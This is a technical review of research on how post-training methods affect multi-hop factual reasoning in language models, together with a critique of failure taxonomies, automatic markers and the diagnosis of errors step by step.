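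Kabra and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Qwen3 models' gains come entirely from learning to combine facts. Their control trains a model to use the tags but not to keep its answer short, and F1 penalises extra words, so some of the gain may come from shorter answers. The models may also have become better at finding the right sentence among irrelevant paragraphs. Stronger evidence that they learned to combine facts is that their reasoning on MuSiQue questions contained the right intermediate answers more often as training went on, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

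They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions. Both used arithmetic word problems, for which a program could write out every step. (Strictly, this is not trace imitation, because no other model wrote the solutions, but the training works the same way.)

| Model and test | Before | Supervised on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
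| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA (F1) | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

The models learned the arithmetic with both methods, but only reinforcement learning clearly improved their HotpotQA scores. Those scores have standard errors of about two points, so the changes after supervised training could be due to chance. It is a little surprising that arithmetic practice helps with questions about Wikipedia articles. The skill that transfers may be quite general, such as working through a problem in order and keeping track of intermediate results.

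### Learning the parts first

Some questions require a model to combine a fact from a document with one from memory. For example, a document might name a magazine's new chief editor, while the model has to recall who the editor's business partner is. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied such questions in *From Atomic to Composite* using invented biographies. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on one set and supplied facts from another set in prompts.

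One version of the model had supervised practice on questions that needed only memory and on others that needed only the prompt. Another practised on mixed questions directly. The table shows their accuracy on new mixed questions:

| Supervised practice | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Sequence with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-only and prompt-only questions | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
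| Mixed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

An unpractised relation, such as "advisor", appears in the biographies but in none of the practice questions. Direct practice on mixed questions gave excellent results on familiar sequences and poor ones on these. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 26.25%, which would put the second version slightly ahead, but the collapse from 90.3% remains.)

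Cheng and colleagues then used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train several versions of the model on the same 12,800 mixed questions. The version that had practised both component skills nearly doubled its accuracy on all three tests. Versions that had practised on a tenth or a fifth of the mixed questions started from similar accuracy but gained almost nothing. Versions that had practised only one component skill did not generalise well either. When the version with both skills was instead given more supervised training on the 12,800 questions, it did better on familiar sequences but much worse on unpractised relations.

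The component skills were already multi-hop, because the memory-only and prompt-only questions also took two to five steps. The model first learned to follow chains within memory and within the prompt, and reinforcement learning then taught it to follow chains that crossed between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model knowing only single facts would learn to combine them.

The type of error also changed. Cheng and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, and located the first mistake in each answer. The share of these mistakes at steps that required recall rose from 14% to 70%, and the first mistakes came much later in the chain. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly improved the model's use of the prompt, which left recall as the most common problem. But an early mistake hides whatever would have gone wrong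 later, so many of the recall failures may have already existed before training.

### Practising the parts is not enough

In artificial tasks, researchers can remove factual recall and test whether practice on separate steps teaches a model to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that turn one string of characters into another. In a made-up example, *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its first letter, so *g*(*f*("abc")) is "ccba". The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions then improved only single functions, as Yuan and colleagues explain in a post on the work. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two taught the model to handle new pairs and longer combinations. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual steps. Ordinary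 next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry with data structures. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Over the same number of training steps, practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while practice on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. Models given supervised training on worked solutions did well on problems of the trained size but much worse on larger ones, where the performance of models trained with reinforcement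 learning declined less.

In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same pattern. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed problems that needed both.

Training on short combinations can help models with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models trained on chains of two problems did better on chains of three than models trained on the original separate problems. Accuracy was 69.4% against 40.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 80.4% against 70.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

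It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach combination to a model that has had no earlier examples of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that could solve each part of a chained algebra problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results from Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pre-trained model, which had probably already been trained on many combined procedures.

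Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raised that possibility in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, and avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch. The model learned rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and had to reduce long strings to a single letter. In 40% of the training problems, it could not finish within the length limit by applying one rule at a time, so it had to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of similar difficulty within 16 attempts.

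However, merged steps rarely appeared unless pre-training had included runs of consecutive reductions. A model that had seen about as many reductions, but fewer in a row, developed merged steps to a lesser extent. This fits Karmim and colleagues' results, in which models also depended on combinations in their training text.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. The model could already eliminate one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for that method, within 16 attempts each. Before the training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

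### Why reinforcement learning and imitation can differ

The string-rewriting experiment also suggests why imitation might teach less. For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model to copy its own successful attempts. The model trained this way improved faster at first, then levelled off, and it used many more invalid shortcuts.

Suppose a model makes *G* attempts at a question and *n* of them succeed. Some feature, such as an invalid step, appears in *k*₊ of the successful attempts and *k*₋ of the failed ones. For a given *n*, GRPO raises or lowers the probability of that feature in proportion to

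$$
\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}
$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four of them succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and three failures. Training on all eight attempts gives that step a score of 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, so the model learns to avoid it. Training on the successes alone teaches the model to copy all four in full, including the invalid step. Trace imitation has the same limitation because it shows the model only solutions to copy.

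Supervised training can sometimes teach combination, though. Shin and colleagues also tested their method on MuSiQue. They first trained each model on single-fact questions, then had it answer the sub-questions of longer questions in order, and used the final answers as training labels for the full questions. Performance improved at all three model sizes. Accuracy on four-fact questions rose even while the models trained only on questions with two or three facts. The models made little progress when they generated their own labels by answering the full questions in one go. The quality of the training answers may therefore matter as much as the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

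### Training on single facts

*Beyond Reasoning* tests whether reinforcement learning improves recall when the model gets no practice at combining facts. The researchers trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one-fact questions, told them to answer without written reasoning, and rewarded right answers. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models could not simply learn the test answers. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, as marked by a language model:

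| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own right answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 32.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% |

The 13- to 16-point gains from reinforcement learning are large. If a question required two facts of this difficulty, and Llama recalled each independently, it would recall both 22% of the time, up from 9% before the training. The last row shows how much these gains depend on the reward, since rewarding only exact matches left the models with few successes to learn from.

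The improvement seems to come mostly from facts that the models could already produce occasionally. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training. If a model had failed a question but got it right in 9 to 16 of the samples, it had about a 52% chance of answering correctly after training. If none of the samples was right, the chance was only 6% to 13%. The gap between the trained and untrained models was also much smaller when they had 256 attempts at each question. The training therefore seems to help models recall facts that they have stored but can't reliably produce. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5% accuracy, it brought no consistent improvement.

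Rewarding correct final answers can also reinforce false statements. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona while reasoning about a question on something else, then answer that question correctly. The reward then applies to the whole response, including the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, looked for this effect in six models. They extracted false statements from rewarded responses, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and tested each model on them at several points in training.

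On average, a model chose its own false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward than just before it. For false statements from responses never used in training, the increase was 0.17 points. Models memorised statements they later retracted about as strongly as those they did not retract. They also became 7.23 points less likely to choose "none of the above" when that was the right option.

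These tests offered no true alternative, so they don't show how often a model would make the false statement unprompted. But the probability the models gave the statements also rose after the reward, and the comparison with unrewarded statements is good evidence that the reward caused the rise.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO gives more weight to rare successes. Under its usual formula, with eight attempts, a right answer gets seven times as much weight when it is the only one as when seven of the eight are right. This weighting makes hard questions both useful and risky. In *Beyond Reasoning*, the most useful questions for training were those that a model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on the full data. The models in that study wrote no reasoning, however,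 so they had no false intermediate statements to memorise.

### Three recipes on one base model

The most direct comparison of recipes comes from Yu and colleagues. They started each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA, instead of all the model's weights. The training questions were at depths 2 and 4. One run trained on the correct answers alone, another on written reasoning followed by the answer, and a third used GRPO with a reward mainly for right answers. The table gives stability on single facts and residual failure among the questions that passed both gates:

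| Training | Stability | Failure at depth 2 | Failure at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers | 85.3% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Trace imitation | 85.8% | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 4.2% | 24.5% |

Stability changed by at most about three points, while failure at depth 4 fell by 45 points with reinforcement learning. On its face, this is strong evidence that the training improved combination and left recall unchanged.

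Yu and colleagues also conclude that trace imitation can damage a model's ability to combine facts, but the evidence for this is weak. The untrained model's 69.8% comes from 53 questions, and if the other figures come from similar numbers, a seven-point rise is less than one standard error of the difference. At depth 2, the percentages correspond to 3 failures out of 25 before training and 4 out of 17 after trace imitation. A safer conclusion is that trace imitation did not help. Yu and colleagues also don't specify where the reasoning traces came from, so better traces might have given a better result.

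The 52-point difference between reinforcement learning and trace imitation is far too large to be due to chance. The two methods used the same questions but different amounts of training. With 120 questions, four passes and eight attempts per question in each pass, reinforcement learning used 3,840 graded attempts, whereas four supervised passes would show the model 480 solutions.

The gain could also come from better-formatted answers. In the marking check described earlier, Gemini accepted only 24% of this model's right answers, and the reward used a similar test for a match. A model could therefore improve its score by learning which forms of answer the marker accepts. But training on the correct answers should have taught this too, and the failure rate was still 63.8% after that training, so formatting probably isn't the main explanation.

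### The training questions and the test questions

A more serious problem is that the models may have been trained on the test questions. The benchmark has 30 questions at depth 2 and 90 at each of depths 4, 6 and 8. Yu and colleagues report 120 training questions for depths 2 and 4, 210 when they add depth 6, and 300 when they add depth 8. These totals match the benchmark's exactly. The paper describes no separate test questions for the trained depths, so training and testing most likely used the same ones.

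If so, a model could have learned that the answer to a particular question is "telephone, end of the war, penicillin, moon landing" without getting any better at putting dates in order. The two gates would not detect this, because they check only whether the model knows the individual dates. The comparison between recipes has the same weakness, because Yu and colleagues report it only for depths 2 and 4. It may partly measure how well each recipe taught the answers to these questions. Supervised training on the answers failed, which is some evidence against simple memorisation, but the model got much less practice in that run.

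The depths left out of training are more informative. Yu and colleagues trained four versions with reinforcement learning, the last two for twice as many passes and with larger add-on matrices:

| Depths used in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2, 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% (untrained) | 74.2% (untrained) |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% (untrained) |
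| 2, 4, 6, heavier training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% (untrained) |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, heavier training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Memorised answers to whole questions can't explain the first version's improvement at depth 6, from 78.9% to 59.5%. This improvement is the best evidence in these runs that reinforcement learning taught something more general. But all the questions draw on the same 79 facts, so the model could have learned the order of particular pairs of events and reused it in longer questions.

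The improvement is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap at depth 6. But the first figure comes from only 38 questions, which gives an interval of about 66% to 92%. An interval around 59.5% would extend above 66% even if all 90 questions had passed the gates, so the two intervals would overlap. At depth 8, the fall from 81.1% to 74.2% could easily be due to chance.

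Heavier training widened the difference between trained and untrained depths. If training had made every step more reliable, longer questions should have benefited too. In the third version, failure at depth 4 fell to 8.5%. With a constant error rate per step, failure at depth 8 would then be about 16%, but the model failed 71.9% of the time. Before training, the same kind of prediction was much closer and slightly overestimated failures at the greater depths. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but a model could also learn a real procedure that works only for the lengths it has practised.

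Yu and colleagues report the results for their second version twice. The second report covers more questions, 65 instead of about 54 at depth 4. The extra ones are probably interval questions at depths 7 and 9, which the researchers sometimes group with depths 4 and 6. Subtracting one set of results from the other suggests that the model failed 14 of 22 extra questions before training and about 17 of 24 afterwards. These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, but they show no sign of improvement on questions only slightly longer than the trained ones.

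Yu and colleagues repeated the second recipe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training, the model failed 17.9% of questions at depth 4, 42.9% at depth 6, and 85.7% at depth 8, which was not included in training. They describe this as a replication, but they don't report the model's failure rates before training, so readers can't tell how much it improved.

This weak transfer to longer questions contrasts with the results from *Composition-RL* and Yuan and colleagues. Kabra and colleagues also saw improvement on invented-world questions that were harder than any in training. They trained each model on 10,000 questions, while Yu and colleagues used at most 300 and trained only add-on matrices. More varied training might have worked better, and Yu and colleagues caution that full fine-tuning could give different results.

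### Which recipes move which part

The clearest result for recall is that outcome-based reinforcement learning on single facts makes a model produce facts it has already stored more reliably. That experiment did not test multi-hop questions, but Ma and Hewitt trained on trivia and saw a small gain on HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, even under lenient marking. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning can also strengthen false facts, so its overall effect on recall may be mixed.

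Outcome-based reinforcement learning on questions that require several steps has the best evidence for improving combination. It has improved performance on new problems in experiments where learning new facts could not help, although part of the gain on real questions may come from searching the documents better. Practice on the individual steps seems to be necessary but is rarely enough. There is much less evidence for closed-book questions about real facts, where Yu and colleagues report large gains, but mostly on questions with the same numbers of steps as those used in training.

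Trace imitation and supervised training on worked solutions can teach a familiar pattern very well. In these experiments, they carried over less well than reinforcement learning to new relations, longer problems and real questions. The difference was fairly consistent, but most of the evidence comes from small models and program-generated solutions. It doesn't show that imitating a strong model's reasoning must fail, and Shin and colleagues improved combination on MuSiQue through supervised training on good answers to combined questions.

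None of these experiments isolates the effect of ordinary instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues' results for base models are a poor guide to that effect because of the format problem described earlier.

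## Can a wrong answer be traced to the step that failed?

Experiments on post-training compare models across hundreds of answers, but a developer who wants to fix a model may also want to know why a particular answer is wrong. The model may have missed the bridge entity, put two dates in the wrong order or just worded its answer badly. A failure taxonomy is a fixed list of labels for such errors, which people or another model assign after reading the written reasoning. The labels are useful only if different readers choose the same label for the same error and the step they blame actually caused it.

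### From four labels to seven

The first condition is hard to meet. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* had to revise its labelling scheme twice. The first version had four labels: effective reasoning, underthinking, overthinking and faulty reasoning. Annotators could not reliably tell concise reasoning from underthinking, or overthinking from reasoning that was long and wrong, and "faulty" became a catch-all.

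The second version had ten categories based on counting hops, where a hop is a step that takes evidence from a new document. Annotators compared the number of hops the model made with the number the question required, and noted whether the hops and the final answer were right. The categories still overlapped, so an invented step near the start could count as an irrelevant hop, part of an incomplete chain, or a misreading of the question. Annotators also had trouble separating shortcuts from flawed logic.

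The final version has seven categories:

| Hops the model made | Categories |
|---|---|
| As many as required | All correct, or some wrong |
| Fewer than required | All correct, or some wrong |
| More than required | Irrelevant hops after the required ones (trailing), or before or among them (early) |
| Any number | Misread the question |

The label comes with two yes-or-no markers. Coverage records whether the model used every necessary document. Overthinking records whether it dwelt on useless details or kept rechecking the same thing.

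The ten-category version had a separate label for answers with correct hops and a wrong conclusion, but the final version drops it. That label was the closest the scheme had to one for failing to combine known facts. If a model finds the dates of two events and then names the later one as the earlier, all its hops are correct. Annotators still recorded whether the final answer was right, so these cases can be recovered, but not from the category alone.

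Agreement between annotators rose substantially over the three versions, both as a raw percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Clearer definitions probably explain much of the rise, though practice may have helped too.

### What the labels found

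The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and an easier benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the necessary documents came with them. Of 1,440 answers, the researchers dropped 360 because the supplied text did not contain the right answer. (The published percentages fit 203 questions per model, or 1,218 answers, instead of the 1,080 this would leave.)

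On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the required hops, all correct, on about 80% of questions. On MuSiQue, the larger models did so on 45% to 65%. The most common fault was making too many hops. Overthinking was also frequent:

| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.7% | 12.0% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3% | 29.3% | 41.2% |
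| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.3% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7% | 41.3% | 26.5% |

Questions with more hops were harder. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model made fully correct hops on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. On four-hop questions, early irrelevant hops appeared in 73% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and 45% of Claude's. The four-hop percentages match 1, 8 and 5 answers out of 11, so they are very uncertain.

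The paper calls overthinking a systematic driver of wrong answers and reports that on HotpotQA it almost always led to a wrong answer. But the paper also reports high accuracy on HotpotQA, which is hard to reconcile with overthinking rates of up to 41%. Hard questions could also cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. The labels show only that overthinking and wrong answers occur together, and it would take a different kind of experiment to show whether one causes the other.

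To save time, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini list the hops in each answer and then choose a category. It agreed with the human label on 74% to 93% of answers for 2WikiMultiHopQA, depending on the model, 65% to 76% for HotpotQA and 47% to 78% for MuSiQue. Even the higher figures make the judge look better than it is, because they include agreement by chance. If people put 80% of a model's answers in one category, a judge that always chose that category would agree with them 80% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

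### Labelling one answer

One HotpotQA question is whether Lawson or American Music Club has more members, and the expected answer is Lawson. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) prints several attempts by Qwen3-8B to answer it.

The article on Lawson lists four members, and the one on American Music Club names only its leader, Mark Eitzel. In its first attempt, the model picks out both facts and finds an article about an album that mentions songs written by other members of American Music Club. It then looks at a second album and two unrelated bands, switches repeatedly between Lawson and American Music Club as the larger band, and runs out of space before giving an answer.

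Under the final scheme of *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, the question requires two hops, presumably one to each band's article. The model covered both articles but used more than two documents, so it made too many hops and clearly qualifies for the overthinking marker.

Choosing between early and trailing irrelevance is harder. If reading the article on American Music Club completes the second hop, the extra documents come afterwards and the label is trailing irrelevance. If the hop is incomplete because the model never found a number, early irrelevance fits better. Careful annotators could disagree, and neither label identifies the underlying problem, which is that the articles, as the model describes them, don't give the band's size.

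On its second attempt, the model reasons that Eitzel and two others make at least three members, so Lawson, with four, has more. That doesn't follow, because a band with at least three members could have five. The program still marked the attempt right because the answer is "Lawson".

### A scheme with a separate label for the bridge entity

Zhou uses five categories, which are closer to the distinction between finding facts and combining them:

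- **Retrieval focus:** the model starts from the wrong passage.
- **Bridge failure:** it finds the right passage but misses the bridge entity.
- **Hallucination:** it invents a fact that the documents don't contain.
- **Inference error:** it has the information but makes a mistake in logic or arithmetic.
- **Formatting mismatch:** it reaches the right conclusion but gives it in the wrong form.

Only the first fatal error gets a label, since later errors often follow from it. Suppose a model has to find the date of birth of Radiohead's singer, and it reads the article on the band but picks out the guitarist. Zhou's scheme labels this a bridge failure. The seven-category scheme labels it as the right number of hops with some wrong, the same label it would give if the model had identified Thom Yorke and then misread his date of birth.

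The categories are sensible, but the labels assigned in the experiment were poor. Zhou took 100 HotpotQA questions that Qwen3-8B had failed at first and had the model diagnose its own errors. Software restricted it to the five labels. In the first round, it chose formatting mismatch 96 times and retrieval focus four times. It never chose bridge failure, hallucination or inference error.

Some of the formatting labels were right, as when the model answered "Three" and the reference was "three centuries". Zhou thinks strict string matching filled the set with errors like this, and that a small model under tight format rules tends to pick the shallowest explanation. The labels didn't help the model correct itself either. It ended with 38 right answers when it had to use them and 50 when it could reflect in free text, although a difference of that size could be chance.

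The question about the two bands shows how a labeller can go wrong. In the run with labels, the model's second attempt ended with "Lawson", in the required form. The program marked it wrong because it extracted only an ellipsis as the answer, probably the placeholder from the instructions that the model had repeated at the start. The model then diagnosed a retrieval error and wrote that American Music Club was probably the larger band. It succeeded on the third attempt only by rejecting this advice. Zhou presents the retrieval label as the discovery of a deeper error, but the second answer contained no error.

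### How Yu and colleagues sorted 251 failures

Yu and colleagues used a taxonomy to check how many of their residual composition failures were real. They sorted 251 cases in which a model had passed both gates and Gemini 2.5 Flash had then marked its answer to the full question wrong:

| Label | Cases | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or interval boundary | 88 | structural |
| Wrong type of answer | 31 | structural |
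| Refusal to answer | 27 | structural |
| Lost an intermediate fact | 25 | structural |
| Attached a fact to the wrong event | 10 | structural |
| Format or scoring problem | 70 | artefact |

The paper counts 181 cases, or 72%, as structural, meaning the model really failed to combine the facts. The other 70 make up 28%, although the paper's text says such problems inflate the failure rate by only 14% to 21%.

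The structural group is rather broad. It includes refusals, and the paper mentions mismatched answer types as a common problem among the 70 artefacts too. Without the refusals and mismatched answer types, 123 cases remain, or 49%.

The 251 cases all come from the 360 shared-fact questions and the mixed-domain set, not the main benchmark, so they provide little evidence about why models fail to rank eight events. The sorting was a "rule-assisted" second pass, and the paper reports no measure of agreement for it.

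The five printed examples raise a more basic problem:

| Question | Model's answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What came first, the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War? | Refused | End of the war |
| Which major war fell between German unification and the start of the First World War? | Franco-Prussian War | Spanish-American War |
| What happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing? | Yuri Gagarin's Vostok 1 flight | Cuban Missile Crisis |
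| Which event occurred between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb? | Russian Revolution, Great Depression and others | French Revolution |
| What happened before the Panama Canal, the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase? | American Revolutionary War | California Gold Rush |

The first two are real failures. The Franco-Prussian War began in 1870, before Germany unified in 1871.

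The third answer is correct, so the question has at least two right answers. The reference answer for the fourth, the French Revolution of 1789, is wrong because it is about 90 years too early. The light bulb dates from 1879 and the war ended in 1918. The model's list includes an event from that interval, the Russian Revolution of 1917, along with others outside it.

The last question is ambiguous. Both events are correct if it means which of the two preceded the canal, but the American Revolutionary War is a good answer if it means what preceded all three.

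Yu and colleagues label the Vostok 1 answer as the loss of an intermediate fact, but nothing in the answer suggests that the model forgot one end of the interval. When a faulty reference answer causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, anyone sorting the failures has to assign the error to a step, and the taxonomy always includes one they can choose. At least two of the five examples that Yu and colleagues chose to illustrate their categories have faulty references or more than one right answer, though five examples can't show how often this happened.

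Other benchmarks have similar faults. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a search system for multi-hop questions, attributes six of the failures it classified (12%) to the dataset. In these cases, the question was about one person or place and the reference answer was about another with the same name, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan. The system correctly distinguished the two but was marked wrong. Anyone classifying failures should therefore check the reference answers before looking for faulty steps.

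### Checking the automatic marker

A correct reference answer is not enough if the marker fails to recognise a match. Yu and colleagues tested Gemini on 225 answers from three models. One of the authors judged each answer without seeing Gemini's verdict, then went back over the disagreements with the verdict in view. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Author: right | Author: wrong |
|---|---|---|
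| Gemini: right | 74 | 9 |
| Gemini: wrong | 57 | 85 |

Gemini accepted only 57% of the right answers, as noted earlier, and 40% of the 142 answers it rejected were right.

These errors raise the residual failure rate. If *f* is the true failure rate, *r* the share of right answers that the marker accepts and *a* the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

$$
\text{measured failure} = f(1-a) + (1-f)(1-r)
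$$

With the rates from this sample, a true failure rate of 40% would come out as 62%.

Gemini must have accepted a larger share of right answers on the benchmark as a whole than in this sample of mostly difficult cases, where it accepted only 24% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At that rate, the model would appear to fail at least 76% of the time even if it were perfect, but its measured failure rate at depth 2 was 12.0%. The check doesn't show how much better Gemini did on ordinary cases.

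Marking errors also affect the gates. For each date, the marker must accept the model's answers to four rewordings and a sub-question, so a question with two dates requires ten accepted answers and a ranking of eight events requires 40. Suppose a model knows every date and the marker wrongly rejects 2% of its answers, independently. The model would pass the gates on 82% of two-date questions but only 45% of eight-date ones. Marking errors, rather than the model's own mistakes, could therefore explain some of the shortage of long questions that pass the gates.

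A marker that is too lenient causes the opposite problem. Gemini accepted "early 17th century" for 1608 and sometimes marked a refusal to answer a single-fact question as correct. Either error can let a question through the gates when the model doesn't know a date well enough. If the model then fails the full question, the protocol records a failure to combine facts, though the cause is missing knowledge. Only nine of the 225 answers were wrongly accepted, so this is probably the smaller problem.

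The check also left out Qwen3-8B, the model with the best results at depth 2. Yu and colleagues sampled 75 of its answers but excluded them all because many were refusals to answer questions about invented people and objects. Gemini had marked 46 of 50 such answers wrong, even though refusing was the right response. These grading errors are a good reason to drop those 50 answers, but Yu and colleagues could have kept the other 25.

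In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better check on a different task. Two annotators assessed 500 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning about MuSiQue questions, using the automatic judge's four yes-or-no tests. These included whether the answer followed from the reasoning and whether the cited documents supported it. The judge agreed with the human labels 93% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.78. The kappa for Gemini was 0.44.

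The comparison favors the second judge, because its cases were not picked for difficulty and its questions were narrower. But the design is easy to copy. At least two people should label a random sample without seeing each other's verdicts or the machine's, and the results should be reported separately for each model.

### What written reasoning can show

Even perfect agreement between annotators would only mean that they read the text the same way, and the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own measure, which tests whether the reasoning is consistent and supported by the documents, not whether it reveals the model's computation.

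The risk of blaming the wrong step depends on how much the model writes. In the main test by Yu and colleagues, a model had at most four sentences to recall and compare sometimes 11 or more events. Most of the comparisons may never have appeared in the text, so a label such as "lost an intermediate fact" is partly a guess based on the final answer. When a model writes out every step, each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a written mistake is much more likely to be the real cause of a wrong answer.

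One alternative is to ask for the steps separately. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) defines the root cause of a wrong answer as the first step that is wrong even though every earlier answer it depends on is right. For example, if a model puts Tesla's age at death at 87 and then correctly names element 87 as francium, the root cause is the wrong age.

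In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B was given the correct breakdown of each MuSiQue question and answered each sub-question ten times, and its confidence was judged by how well the ten answers agreed. When the final answer was wrong, the step with the lowest confidence was the root cause 70% of the time. This is useful, but MuSiQue questions have only two to four steps, so picking a step at random would succeed roughly 40% of the time, or more often if the last step is not a candidate. The method also needs the correct breakdown, and a model that fails a sub-question asked separately may not have failed at that step when answering the full question.

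Other tests show how much a diagnosis depends on the task. When Llama-3.1-70B only had to identify which steps depended on which, its most common error was skipping an intermediate link. When it also had to answer the sub-questions, its most common error was a wrong answer backed by the wrong evidence. When it had to write the sub-questions too, it usually wrote too few. Many of Qwen3-8B's apparent errors came from copying the structure of an example in the prompt.

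Whether a wrong answer counts as a search error or a reasoning error also depends on how successful retrieval is defined. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) reports that the text retrieved for 2WikiMultiHopQA contained the answer for 81% of questions, but contained every entity needed to work it out for only 66%. For roughly 15% of questions, then, a wrong answer is a reasoning error if the text only has to contain the answer, but a search error if it has to contain every needed entity.

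### Repairing one step

The most direct way to test a label is to correct the step it marks as the failure and see whether the answer changes. In the Tesla example, a researcher would change 87 to 86 and let the model continue. If the answer changes to "radon", the wrong age was very likely the cause. If it remains "francium", the answer did not depend on the written age, and a label based on the text would have been wrong.

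The repair must not give away the answer. If the new text read "86, the atomic number of radon", the model could copy the last word and the test would show nothing. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs this risk. It has a model make the smallest possible correction to one step of a failed attempt, but shows that model the right final answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter. It alters the conclusion of one step and checks whether the final answer moves in a direction fixed beforehand. The edit must be small, make sense in context, and neither mention nor hint at the expected answer.

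A repair test also needs a comparison, because models often give different answers when they try again, and some wrong answers would become right without any repair. A researcher should restart the model from the same point several times with the original step and several times with the corrected one. If the correct answer, "radon", appears in 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, the step matters. If it appears in 50% and 55%, there is little support for labeling that step as the one that failed.

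Repairs can also test broader categories of error. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* labelled some errors as failures to extract a fact from a passage the system had already found. None of the search improvements it tried fixed these errors, as expected if the label was right. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier use an instruction that directs a model's attention to chosen positions in the text. If the instruction fixes an error, the model had probably overlooked the evidence, and if it doesn't, it becomes more likely that the model failed to combine the evidence.

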